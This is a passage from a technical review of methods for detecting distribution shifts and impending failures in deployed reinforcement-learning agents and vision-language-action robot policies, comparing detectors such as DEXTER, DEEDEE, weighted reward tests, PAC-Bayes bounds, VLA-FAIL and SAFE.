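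This matters in CartPole, where the unusual first steps of a normal run can push an AUROC well below 0.5. The rule would raise the AUROC of Haider and colleagues' density detector from 0.27 to 0.73. The detection times also raise doubts, because DEXTER+C took between 42 and 54 steps in all ten minor settings, whatever the disturbance, which could happen if most of the alarms were false. However, Mittag and colleagues found no significant drift in DEXTER's scores over normal runs in six simulators, which did not include CartPole.

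### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari and colleagues kept DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. They named the result DEEDEE. Its abstract describes the two statistics as an episode-wise mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data, but the algorithm computes both within the current window. The first is the mean of the ten readings. The second compares the last reading with the nine before it:

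similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

The constants s and σ set the scale. Unlike DEXTER, DEEDEE needs tuning, and Aljaafari and colleagues chose σ using 100 validation episodes.

The DEEDEE paper reports a roughly 600-fold reduction in compute. Training DEEDEE on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. The table shows average AUROCs for the CartPole and Reacher settings, including results for versions of DEEDEE that use only one of its statistics.

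| Detector | ARNO (12 settings) | ARNS (12 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DEXTER | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DEEDEE | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DEEDEE, mean only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| DEEDEE, similarity only | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The mean alone nearly matched DEXTER in ARNO and beat it in ARNS. One possible reason is that each cut in DEXTER's trees uses one of 794 features, and most of these may be irrelevant to the fault and dilute the useful ones. Irrelevant dimensions hurt the Mahalanobis detector in a similar way in Li and colleagues' image experiments.

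DEEDEE had no such advantage on Haider and colleagues' disturbances. Across 20 settings in Pusher and Reacher, it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.79 for DEXTER. On the severe disturbances in Reacher, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.89 for PEDM. DEEDEE doesn't use actions as input either.

Aljaafari and colleagues call it intriguing that DEEDEE detects correlated noise without using autocorrelation as a feature. They also ask whether it detects only that noise has appeared, whatever its type. DEEDEE can probably detect the correlation because correlated errors make the mean of several readings vary more. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 both before and after it becomes correlated. The mean of ten independent readings has a variance of 0.1, because the errors largely cancel. With a 1-step correlation of 0.95, they hardly cancel, and the variance of the mean is 0.85. A detector that measured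 only how far the mean lies from zero would then reach an AUROC of 0.79. The mean-only DEEDEE scored 0.80 in five of the six CartPole settings in ARNO. The match may be partly coincidence, since those readings also contain the cart's own movement.

The similarity responds even more directly. When the noise becomes correlated, the last reading resembles the ones before it, so the expected value of d falls from 18 to about 4. Both statistics therefore change even if the amount of noise does not, and DEEDEE doesn't need new noise to appear in order to detect the shift.

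The tests are therefore less demanding than they appear. Detectors that score one transition at a time fail, but the correlation is strong enough to show up in a ten-step mean. A weaker correlation would be a harder test, since with a coefficient of 0.3 the same calculation gives the mean an AUROC of only 0.59. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks, including faults designed to deceive the detector.

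A change in how two sensors move together would also be harder to detect. Suppose a robot's two wheel-speed sensors normally rise and fall together, then one starts replaying its readings from an earlier drive. Each stream still looks normal by itself. DEXTER and DEEDEE score each number separately and average the results, so both could miss the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues leave testing noise that is correlated across sensors to future work.

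### DEXTER on other faults

Mittag and colleagues later tested DEXTER on four other faults: random sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. They used six simulators, with ten policies in each. Their comparison includes a much simpler detector that also reads a window of observations but uses only basic statistics, such as means, spreads and differences between successive readings.

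| Detector | AUROC | Detection delay (steps) | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 0.2 ms |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 18 ms |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 131.8 | 18 ms |
| Basic window statistics | 0.898 | 38.9 | 0.01 ms |

The basic statistics came within a percentage point of DEXTER at about a thousandth of the computing time. DEXTER also had no advantage on subtle faults here, scoring 0.780 to PEDM's 0.827 at the weakest of five severity levels. These results count against a general advantage for DEXTER on small changes, but they don't contradict its lead in ARNO and ARNS, because none of the four faults was autocorrelated noise.

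CUSUM appears to have slowed detection, but the delays for DEXTER and DEXTER+C are not directly comparable because DEXTER+C used a stricter threshold. DEXTER's threshold allowed alarms on about 5% of normal steps, which makes an early alarm more likely. Mittag and colleagues calibrated DEXTER+C on the highest sum in each normal episode.

Combining evidence from several steps also helps detectors that predict transitions. When Mittag and colleagues averaged the scores of their own detector, ACTI, over 20 steps instead of using each score alone, its AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969 at the middle severity level, but the average delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

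However, a longer window can't make up for leaving out the agent's actions. On the delayed-observation fault in LunarLander, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.51, because a delayed stream contains the same patterns as an undelayed one. A simple model that predicted each next state from the current state and action reached 0.69, since the delayed readings no longer matched the engine commands recorded with them.

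## Rewards: detecting only changes that hurt

A detector of unfamiliar data can do best on shifts that hardly matter. PEDM, for example, did best in CartPole, where the disturbances Haider and colleagues introduced barely lowered the policy's reward. An operator who stops the machine at every such alarm loses working time and gains little safety. Monitoring rewards avoids these alarms because it tracks how well the agent performs rather than how unusual its surroundings are.

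### Harmful and harmless shifts

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the policy and on the measure of performance. Stronger gravity harms a lander whose policy brakes too late, but it may not harm one whose policy corrects for the extra speed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD in terms of the policy's performance. It gives every run of a robot a score between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, and counts new conditions as OOD only if the policy's expected score is higher there than in training. A drone that moves to a room with fewer obstacles is usually not OOD by this definition, although its images look different.

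Expected cost is an average, so it can stay the same after a dangerous change. A drone with a cost of 0.3 on every flight has the same expected cost as one that flies perfectly 70% of the time and crashes, at a cost of 1, the other 30%. If a drone went from the first pattern to the second, the change would count as harmless under the definition. An operator who cares mostly about crashes needs a cost function that gives crashes more weight.

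A harmless shift can also be an early warning. A policy that works in a light wind may fail if the wind strengthens, and a performance monitor raises no alarm until performance drops. Monitoring performance therefore suits an operator who must decide whether to stop the agent now, but someone planning maintenance or retraining may also want to know about harmless shifts.

### Weighting the rewards in an episode

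The obvious monitor compares the mean reward of recent episodes with the normal mean. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this wastes information, because rewards vary much more at some steps of an episode than at others. Rewards at different steps are also correlated, and in HalfCheetah the correlations last for hundreds of steps.

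Greenberg and Mannor treat the T rewards of an episode as one vector X. From recorded normal episodes, they estimate the covariance matrix Σ of these rewards. Their test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so each step's weight is the sum of one column of the inverse covariance matrix. An unusually low s triggers the alarm. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the shift lowers the reward by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the shift. Without normality, the test is still at least as powerful as one based on the plain mean once it covers many episodes.

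Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and a shift lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is √101 ≈ 10.05, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted test multiplies the noisier reward by 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the fall is one full standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor express the advantage as an asymptotic power gain:

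G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / T² = (1.01 × 101) / 4 ≈ 25.5

The plain mean needs about 25.5 times as many episodes as the weighted test to detect the same shift equally often. With ten episodes, normally distributed rewards and a 5% false-alarm rate, the plain mean would detect the shift 15% of the time and the weighted test 94% of the time.

The weights also allow testing partway through an episode, using the covariance of only the steps so far, whereas a monitor that uses episode totals can only test after the episode ends.

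### Keeping false alarms at 5%

A monitor that tests repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor tested several times per episode and looked back over both a short and a long window of recent episodes. The short window catches large drops in reward quickly, while the long window contains enough data to reveal small ones.

| Simulator | Steps per episode | Normal episodes recorded | Episodes looked back over | Tests in one monitored run |
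|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 3 and 30 | 1,200 over 30 episodes |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 and 50 | 4,000 over 50 episodes |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 3 and 30 | 600 over 30 episodes |

To set the threshold, they used a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by resampling old data. It works as follows:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the normal recordings, with replacement, and join them into one long run.
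2. Carry out every test that the monitor would make during that run, and record the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed.
3. Repeat this many times. The threshold is the value that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the simulated runs.

The bootstrap resamples whole episodes, which preserves the dependence between steps. Resampling single rewards would ignore that dependence and make the method invalid. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a whole run of 30 or 50 episodes, and all the tests had false-alarm rates close to 5% on new normal episodes. The bootstrap assumes that episodes are independent of one another, so it could be unreliable if, for example, a motor warms up over a morning's work.

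Recording thousands of normal episodes may be impractical for a real robot. In HalfCheetah, however, 300 were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably.

### Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

The agents had to hold a pendulum upright, make a HalfCheetah run fast, or make a simulated human walk without falling. Greenberg and Mannor then changed the physics or raised the control cost, which is the penalty in the reward for using force. Raising the control cost doesn't change the fixed policy's observations, actions or transitions, so a detector that uses only those signals can't detect it.

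The weighted tests detected the higher control cost in every run in all three simulators, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in the mean vector, did very poorly. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed the change even when the control cost tripled.

Pendulum is an extreme case, because the reward's variance at one step can be about 100,000 times its variance at another. This is probably because the agent starts each episode by swinging the pole up from a random position, and the rewards for doing so differ greatly between episodes. Once the pole is upright, the rewards hardly vary, so even a small extra penalty stands out. In HalfCheetah, where the later steps are noisier, the standard tests sometimes detected more changes from the first 100 steps than from ten complete episodes.

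The weighted test gains this power by assuming that the reward falls evenly across steps, and changes to the pendulum's length broke that assumption. With a shorter pole, the average reward rose, but rewards fell at the heavily weighted steps and the test raised an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor count this as a success, since such an alarm can reveal a small change before it grows. But by the usual definition the shift was harmless, because the average reward had risen.

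With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted test failed. In the two-step example, this could happen if the steady reward rose by 0.1 and the noisy one fell by 5. The total would fall by 4.9, but the weighted sum would rise by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the test would treat a large loss as a slight improvement.

A variant that ignores the 10% of steps that look best worked for uneven drops in HalfCheetah but not for Pendulum's extreme weights. Only a combination of this variant, the plain mean and Hotelling's test gave reasonable results in every scenario. An operator who wants to know whether total reward has fallen should therefore run the plain mean alongside the weighted test.

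### A guaranteed bound on cost

Farid and colleagues took a different approach, in which the policy comes with a guarantee before it leaves training. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned policy can do on new cases than on its training cases. The designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies in advance, training turns it into a distribution P, and the robot uses one policy drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's expected cost under training conditions is no more than

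bound = average training cost + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

Here m is the number of training environments, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. The bound is tight for a policy that needed little adjustment and did well in many environments.

If the robot's average cost in new environments exceeds the bound by a wide margin, the conditions have probably become harder. Hoeffding's inequality turns the margin into a p-value. For n independent trials with costs between 0 and 1,

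p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), where τ = average cost − bound

Suppose the bound is 0.30 and the average cost over 20 trials is 0.65. Then τ is 0.35 and p is at most exp(−2 × 20 × 0.1225) = exp(−4.9) ≈ 0.0074. An average this high would be very unlikely if the expected cost were still within the bound.

Small increases in cost take many more trials to detect. If the average cost were 0.35, it would take 600 trials to bring the limit on p down to 0.05. If the true expected cost in training was 0.25, a rise to 0.30 would stay within the bound, so no number of trials could reliably reveal it.

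The PAC-Bayes bound also requires a special training procedure. An operator with an existing policy could instead run the policy in 1,000 fresh normal environments, record the cost in each, and apply Hoeffding's inequality. With 99% confidence, the expected cost would be at most 0.048 above the average recorded cost.

### Mugs, bowls and obstacles

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs. A grasp received a penalty of 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their detectors raised an alarm after four grasps in simulation and three on a real arm. They also spread the mugs over a wider area. The real arm's detectors raised an alarm when the area was 0.5 m across, compared with 0.1 m in training.

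The paper reports a cost bound of 0.10 for the arm, from 500 training mugs with δ = 0.01. But its formula gives at least 0.14 for those values, even if the policy never fails in training. The difference matters only for borderline evidence. For example, three failures in four grasps give a p-value of at most 0.034 with a bound of 0.10, or 0.051 with a bound of 0.14.

The guarantee also covers only a single test after a fixed number of trials, but the quick detection counts of three and four come from checking the result after every grasp. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm will push the false alarm rate above the stated 5%. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles batches of trials and leave continuous monitoring to future work.

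In the other experiment, a drone used a depth image, which shows the distance to each visible surface, to choose a manoeuvre. Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two others, one using the network's highest output probability and the other its highest logit, as some of the action measures in CoinRun do. The policy was trained in environments with nine obstacles, and its expected cost was almost the same (0.02 lower) in environments with four randomly placed obstacles.

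| Detector | Groups of ten four-obstacle environments that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 100% |
| Highest logit | 98.6% |
| Farid and colleagues' detectors | 0.1% |

The two baselines correctly detected that the environments had changed, so these alarms are false only for an operator who wants to detect just the harmful changes. But the baselines also raised alarms on more than 5% of groups of new environments from the training distribution, and those alarms are false for any operator. The baselines did respond to smaller harmful shifts than Farid and colleagues' detectors did.

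On the real drone, ten flights with fewer obstacles triggered no alarm. Narrower gaps made the task harder, but ten flights were too few to trigger an alarm. A fan blowing at about 5 m/s did trigger one. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so a detector that relied on the image or on the policy's output would have missed it.

### Guarantees on both kinds of error

One of Farid and colleagues' detectors has guaranteed limits on both false positives and false negatives. No threshold can guarantee detection of every shift while keeping false alarms rare, but this detector can have both guarantees because it has three possible outputs: "OOD", "within distribution" and "unknown". A false negative here means that it outputs "within distribution" when the expected cost has risen. An output of "unknown" never counts as an error, so a detector that always gave it would meet both guarantees.

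The detector outputs "OOD" only if the average cost is clearly above the upper bound on the training cost, and "within distribution" only if it is clearly below a matching lower bound. The required margin for n trials is

γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

where δ′ is the permitted chance of error from having only n trials. With 20 trials and δ′ = 0.04, the margin is 0.28. In the earlier example, 0.65 − 0.28 = 0.37 is above the bound of 0.30, so the output is "OOD". But if the lower bound is 0.24, even 20 perfect trials can't produce "within distribution", because 0 + 0.28 is above 0.24. It would take at least 28.

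The output "within distribution" therefore requires better performance than in training. If conditions have not changed, a detector with a 5% limit on false negatives gives this output at most 5% of the time and nearly always outputs "unknown". An operator can use it to confirm that a task has become harder or easier, but not that nothing has changed.

### When rewards are scarce or missing

Many agents receive no reward once training ends, which rules out direct reward monitoring, but some still do. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, concerns systems that still receive a reward. Farid and colleagues also point out that a robot can often measure its own performance, for example with a depth sensor that records how close it came to an obstacle.

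Where feedback is expensive, an operator can check a few cases by hand and have a model judge the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct the model's judgements with the human ones:

estimated error = model-judged error on unchecked cases + (true error − model-judged error) on checked cases

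Suppose the model finds errors in 10% of the cases that people haven't checked. In the cases they have checked, the model finds errors in 12% and people find them in 20%. The corrected estimate is 10 + 20 − 12 = 18%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is inaccurate, provided that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same distribution.

The alarm goes off when a lower limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the normal error by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all time steps simultaneously, so the operator can check continuously without invalidating the guarantee. This extends a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that used only true labels.

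Zhang and colleagues tested it with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per time step. An image classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600 as the images became noisier. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the version with only true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels never raised one. When a language model started to receive harder questions, its average error passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the version with only true labels at about step 530.

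The improvement over using true labels alone was modest, and the main settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Averaging the error since deployment also delays the alarm after a long normal period. If the error is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 334 steps to pass 20%. None of the tests involved an agent that acts on its surroundings, but an operator could treat each complete run of a robot as one case.

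The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that measuring a loss of performance without labels is impossible unless we make further assumptions. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the unlabelled data look the same as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which uses disagreement between models to detect deterioration and has a guarantee under certain assumptions about the shift. However, models that all learned the same wrong rule can agree while they fail, as with the value estimates in CoinRun.

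### High scores on the wrong measure

A reward is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what the operator wants. Someone who judged the CoinRun agent by whether it reached the end of the level would see no problem after the coin moved, while the game's own reward would reveal the failure. A better statistical test wouldn't help that person, because the performance they measure hasn't fallen.

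The remedy is to check a random sample of runs against the real goal. Zhang and colleagues' correction can then treat the convenient measure as the model's judgement. If the agent reaches the end of 95% of levels but collects the coin in only 60% of the checked ones, the estimate will reflect the gap. The checker still has to know the real goal, because a person who assumed that reaching the end was enough would also miss the failure.

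### Finding the cause

A fall in reward doesn't show whether a sensor, a motor or the task has changed. The cause matters little if the response is to stop the robot or hand control to a person, but someone repairing the robot needs to know it. The timing of the fall can help identify the cause. Greenberg and Mannor found that some changes in HalfCheetah lowered rewards fairly evenly throughout the episode, while others did so mainly in certain parts.

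A second detector can help identify why rewards fell. If a transition model such as PEDM also shows large errors, changed physics or a faulty sensor is likely. If the transitions remain normal, the reward rule or the task may have changed, or the agent may have entered states that its policy handles badly.

### Warning before the damage

Reward monitoring usually needs some bad outcomes before it can raise an alarm. With a cost bound of 0.30, reaching p ≤ 0.05 takes at least four trials, even if every one has the maximum cost. That may be acceptable when a bad outcome is a dropped mug, but not when it is a car crash.

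With a graded cost, a series of near misses can trigger the alarm without a collision. Farid and colleagues gave their drone a cost of max(0, 1 − d/d₀), where d was its smallest distance from an obstacle and d₀ was a chosen safe distance. With d₀ at 500 mm, a smallest distance of 250 mm gives a cost of 0.5.

Other signals may also change before the reward does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model search agent that began to vary erratically in how many search-and-read steps it took per episode, about fifteen training steps before its reward fell. The agent's policy was changing during training, so a fixed agent in use may not show the same pattern.

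Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tested a signal for fixed agents that doesn't use rewards. It measures how much information the state S and action A give about the next state S′, as a share of the total uncertainty:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

H is entropy, and MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They calculated P and three related measures over windows of 300 steps, and raised an alarm when any of the four was more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. They applied eight disturbances, including sensor noise and stronger gravity, to each of 21 trained HalfCheetah agents. This method detected 89.3% of the changes, with a median delay of 42 windows, or about 2,100 steps. Monitoring the average reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows, or about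 9,200 steps.

These figures don't show that reward monitoring misses half of all harmful shifts. Some of the disturbances were as mild as 1% noise, and Hafez and colleagues don't show that each one lowered performance. Their reward monitor also used a plain mean, which Greenberg and Mannor had found weak in HalfCheetah.

Another problem is that Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. The 36 episodes after each disturbance began contain 120 non-overlapping windows. Even if nothing had changed, a normally distributed measure would stray beyond three standard deviations at least once in about 28% of such runs. With four independent measures, at least one would do so in 73% of runs. The four measures are related, so the true figure may be lower, but part of the method's lead probably comes from having more chances to raise an alarm.

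A more direct approach is to train a network to predict failures. Farid, Snyder and colleagues did this for a drone and a robot arm in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), using PAC-Bayes theory to limit the predictor's error rate. The drone's predictor read the four latest depth images 20 times a second. The drone needed about half a second to stop, so a useful warning had to come at least ten images before a collision.

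| Obstacles | Flights that fail without the predictor | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Some hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

All three wrong predictions on the real drone were false alarms, so the predictor missed none of the 11 flights that would have ended in a crash. With so few such flights, though, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24% (at 95% confidence).

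An overall error rate can be misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of flights fail, a predictor that never warns is wrong only 1% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore also derived separate limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and let the designer choose how much weight each receives in training. Those limits are useful only with enough examples of failure. A policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about ten times in 10,000 training environments, which is too few.

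The guarantees also assume that the robot's new environments come from the same distribution as those used to train the predictor. The predictor can warn of a crash in a new arrangement of familiar obstacles, but its error rate may rise unnoticed after a shift. The earlier cost-based detector is designed for shifts but can raise an alarm only after trials with high costs, so a robot could use both. An operator could also record the predictor's mistakes and test whether their rate exceeds the guaranteed one, just as the detector tests the robot's costs.

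## Instruction-following robots: warning of failure

The drone in Farid, Snyder and colleagues' failure-prediction tests only had to fly past obstacles, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) can control a robot in many different tasks. The model takes camera images, the state of the robot's arm and a written instruction as input, and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts, then add a part that generates actions and train the result on recorded robot demonstrations. Well-known VLAs include OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5.

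A VLA typically plans a short series of actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the model plans again from new images.

Both the images and the instruction can shift. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) lists clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions among the changes that make VLAs fail. An instruction can also ask for something new, which is a task shift, and a VLA may not respond to it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested a π0.5 model trained on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks. When they changed one word of an instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach", and left the scene alone, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the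 named fruit and another object, the robot grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 runs. The model had learned the usual layout of the scene, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right.

### Unfamiliar features and erratic plans

Recording a robot's failures can be expensive or dangerous, so some monitors learn only from normal data. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two such monitors and raises an alarm when either one's score crosses its threshold.

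One detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's last-layer features and those from its training data. Many VLAs generate actions by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, so the features vary even when the images don't. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from one fixed sample of noise. The network has a separate set of features for each planned action. The detector compares each set with its own mean and covariance, and uses the largest distance as the anomaly score.

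The other detector measures whether successive plans agree. Suppose the model plans ten actions and the robot carries out five. The remaining five cover the same moments as the first five of the next plan, so the detector can compare the two:

inconsistency = average of |old position − new position| / v

The average covers the overlapping steps and the three directions of movement. The scale v is the distance the new plan covers in the given direction, with a small minimum so that the score doesn't become extremely large when the robot is nearly still. If the plans differ by 1 cm, the inconsistency is 0.1 during a 10 cm movement but 0.5 during a 2 cm one, where precision matters more.

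A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the detector smooths the score by adding 0.1 times the new inconsistency to 0.9 times the previous score. If the inconsistency jumps from 0 to 1 for a single plan, the score reaches only 0.1. If it stays at 1, the score reaches 0.65 after ten plans.

Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA on six tasks with a real robot, with about 80 runs per combination. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the detector catches across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the results for π0.5.

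| Task | Plan consistency | Feature distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Plan consistency worked best where a confused robot made fast, jerky movements, as in Blocks and Kitchen. Feature distance tended to catch more failures where the robot kept repeating a failed action or defaulted to a movement that didn't fit the scene. It also depended on the chosen noise. In Kitchen, its score of 0.62 had a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.82.

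Plan consistency alone averages 0.89 over all 12 pairs of task and model, and combining it with feature distance averages 0.86, although Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. A better reason to add feature distance is that it often gives an earlier warning, because it needs no smoothing.

Their measure of warning time averages the share of a failing run that passes before the alarm, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. It then takes an area whose maximum depends on how often the robot fails, so the raw score is hard to interpret. For X-VLA in Blocks, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.46, and VLA-FAIL scored 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.46 gives about 0.54, so the alarm came, on average, a little over halfway through a failing run.

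Choosing a working threshold was harder than these scores suggest. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful runs and a 5% false-alarm target, which makes the conformal threshold the highest score in any of those runs. One run with an unusually high score can make a detector nearly useless. Feature distance caught only 7% of X-VLA's failures in Blocks, despite an area under the curve of 0.83. Together, the two detectors caught between 33% of failures (π0.5 in Mixer) and 100% (X-VLA in Kitchen). Using both also raises the permitted false-alarm rate to as much as 10%, because each detector is allowed 5%.

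On a consumer graphics card, the monitor lengthened each planning step only slightly, from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 for X-VLA.

Feature distance can fail when the robot attempts tasks that the normal data don't cover. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary Mahalanobis detector on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm) was 0.670 on familiar tasks but 0.513 on new ones. Guessing would give 0.5. A new task makes the features unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds.

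### Consistent but stuck

Suppose a robot closes its gripper just beside a cup, then moves the empty gripper to the shelf. Each plan continues the previous one smoothly, so a consistency check raises no alarm. If the model saw similar images in training, its features may look normal too. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

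*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which uses separate checks for erratic behaviour and lack of progress. It needs no recorded failures. Its tests included a simulated robot that closes a box and a real one that tucks in a chair.

Sentinel's consistency check, STAC, samples many possible plans at each step and compares their distribution with that of the previous step. Comparing single plans could cause false alarms when a task has several good solutions. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one sampled plan may go left and the next right, even though the distribution of plans hasn't changed.

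Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check video of the robot for a lack of progress. The model can detect that the cup is still on the table even when the arm is moving smoothly.

Both checks are slow with a large VLA. Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 samples per step for STAC and had to run it on recordings because it could not keep up with the robot. Its area under the precision–recall curve also varied widely, from 0.18 to 0.98 on the real robot. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters the scenes and instructions of the LIBERO tasks, it averaged nearly 1.00 for X-VLA but 0.45 for π0.5.

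A vision-language model is slower still. Park and colleagues report that their detector ran over 2,000 times as fast as a monitor of this type and was 13.1% more accurate. Speed may matter little for a robot that is stuck, since a check every few seconds could be enough. Accuracy is a greater concern. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 did no better than guessing when a robot arm carried a book towards the wrong compartment, which is the kind of error that a check on the meaning of the task should catch.

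### Learning from recorded failures

SAFE, a method that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns to recognize failing runs from the VLA's hidden state, the set of features just before the final layer. As Rajaprakash and colleagues describe it, the designer first runs the VLA many times and labels each run a success or a failure. A small network f, called a probe, then learns to turn the hidden state h at each step into a risk score, r = f(h), without changing the VLA.

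The risk score often rises and falls during a successful run, for example while the gripper closes around an object. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

threshold at step t = μₜ + q

Here μₜ is the average risk at step t in successful calibration runs, and q is a margin set by conformal prediction using the same kind of runs. Suppose the average risk is 0.1 at the start and 0.4 during the grasp, and q is 0.15. The alarm goes off at a risk of 0.25 at the start but only at 0.55 during the grasp. A fixed threshold of 0.55 would miss an early rise to 0.3, and a fixed threshold of 0.25 would set off the alarm at every grasp.

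If new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a chosen share α of them will trigger an alarm at any point. The method also requires runs to line up in time. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because some tasks, such as Drawer, varied widely in length between runs.

SAFE's training labels are noisy because it labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Park and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a carrot correctly but fails to place it in a bowl, so even the good grasp is labelled a failure. Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, requires only that a failed run's highest score exceed a successful run's. Training also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the scores after it above those before it. In tests on three VLAs, including runs on a real arm, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best comparable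 classifier. Its alarms came close to the moment human annotators had marked as the start of the failure.

Even a correct risk score may come too late if the harm happens during the next action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one network to assess the current camera image and another to predict how the image's features will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. The monitor scores both the present and predicted features, so it can raise an alarm before the robot moves.

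Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on LIBERO-10. The table shows balanced accuracy and the average share of a failing run that passed before the alarm, counting a missed failure as 1. RND measures how unfamiliar an observation is, and FIPER combines RND with the model's uncertainty about its actions. The version of SAFE tested here reads a single step at a time.

| Monitor | Learns from failures? | OpenVLA: accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: accuracy | π0: alarm time |
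|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | not tested | not tested | 0.578 | 0.235 |
| RND | No | 0.715 | 0.596 | 0.874 | 0.410 |
| FIPER | No | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.518 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.869 | 0.378 |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.770 | 0.326 | 0.865 | 0.395 |

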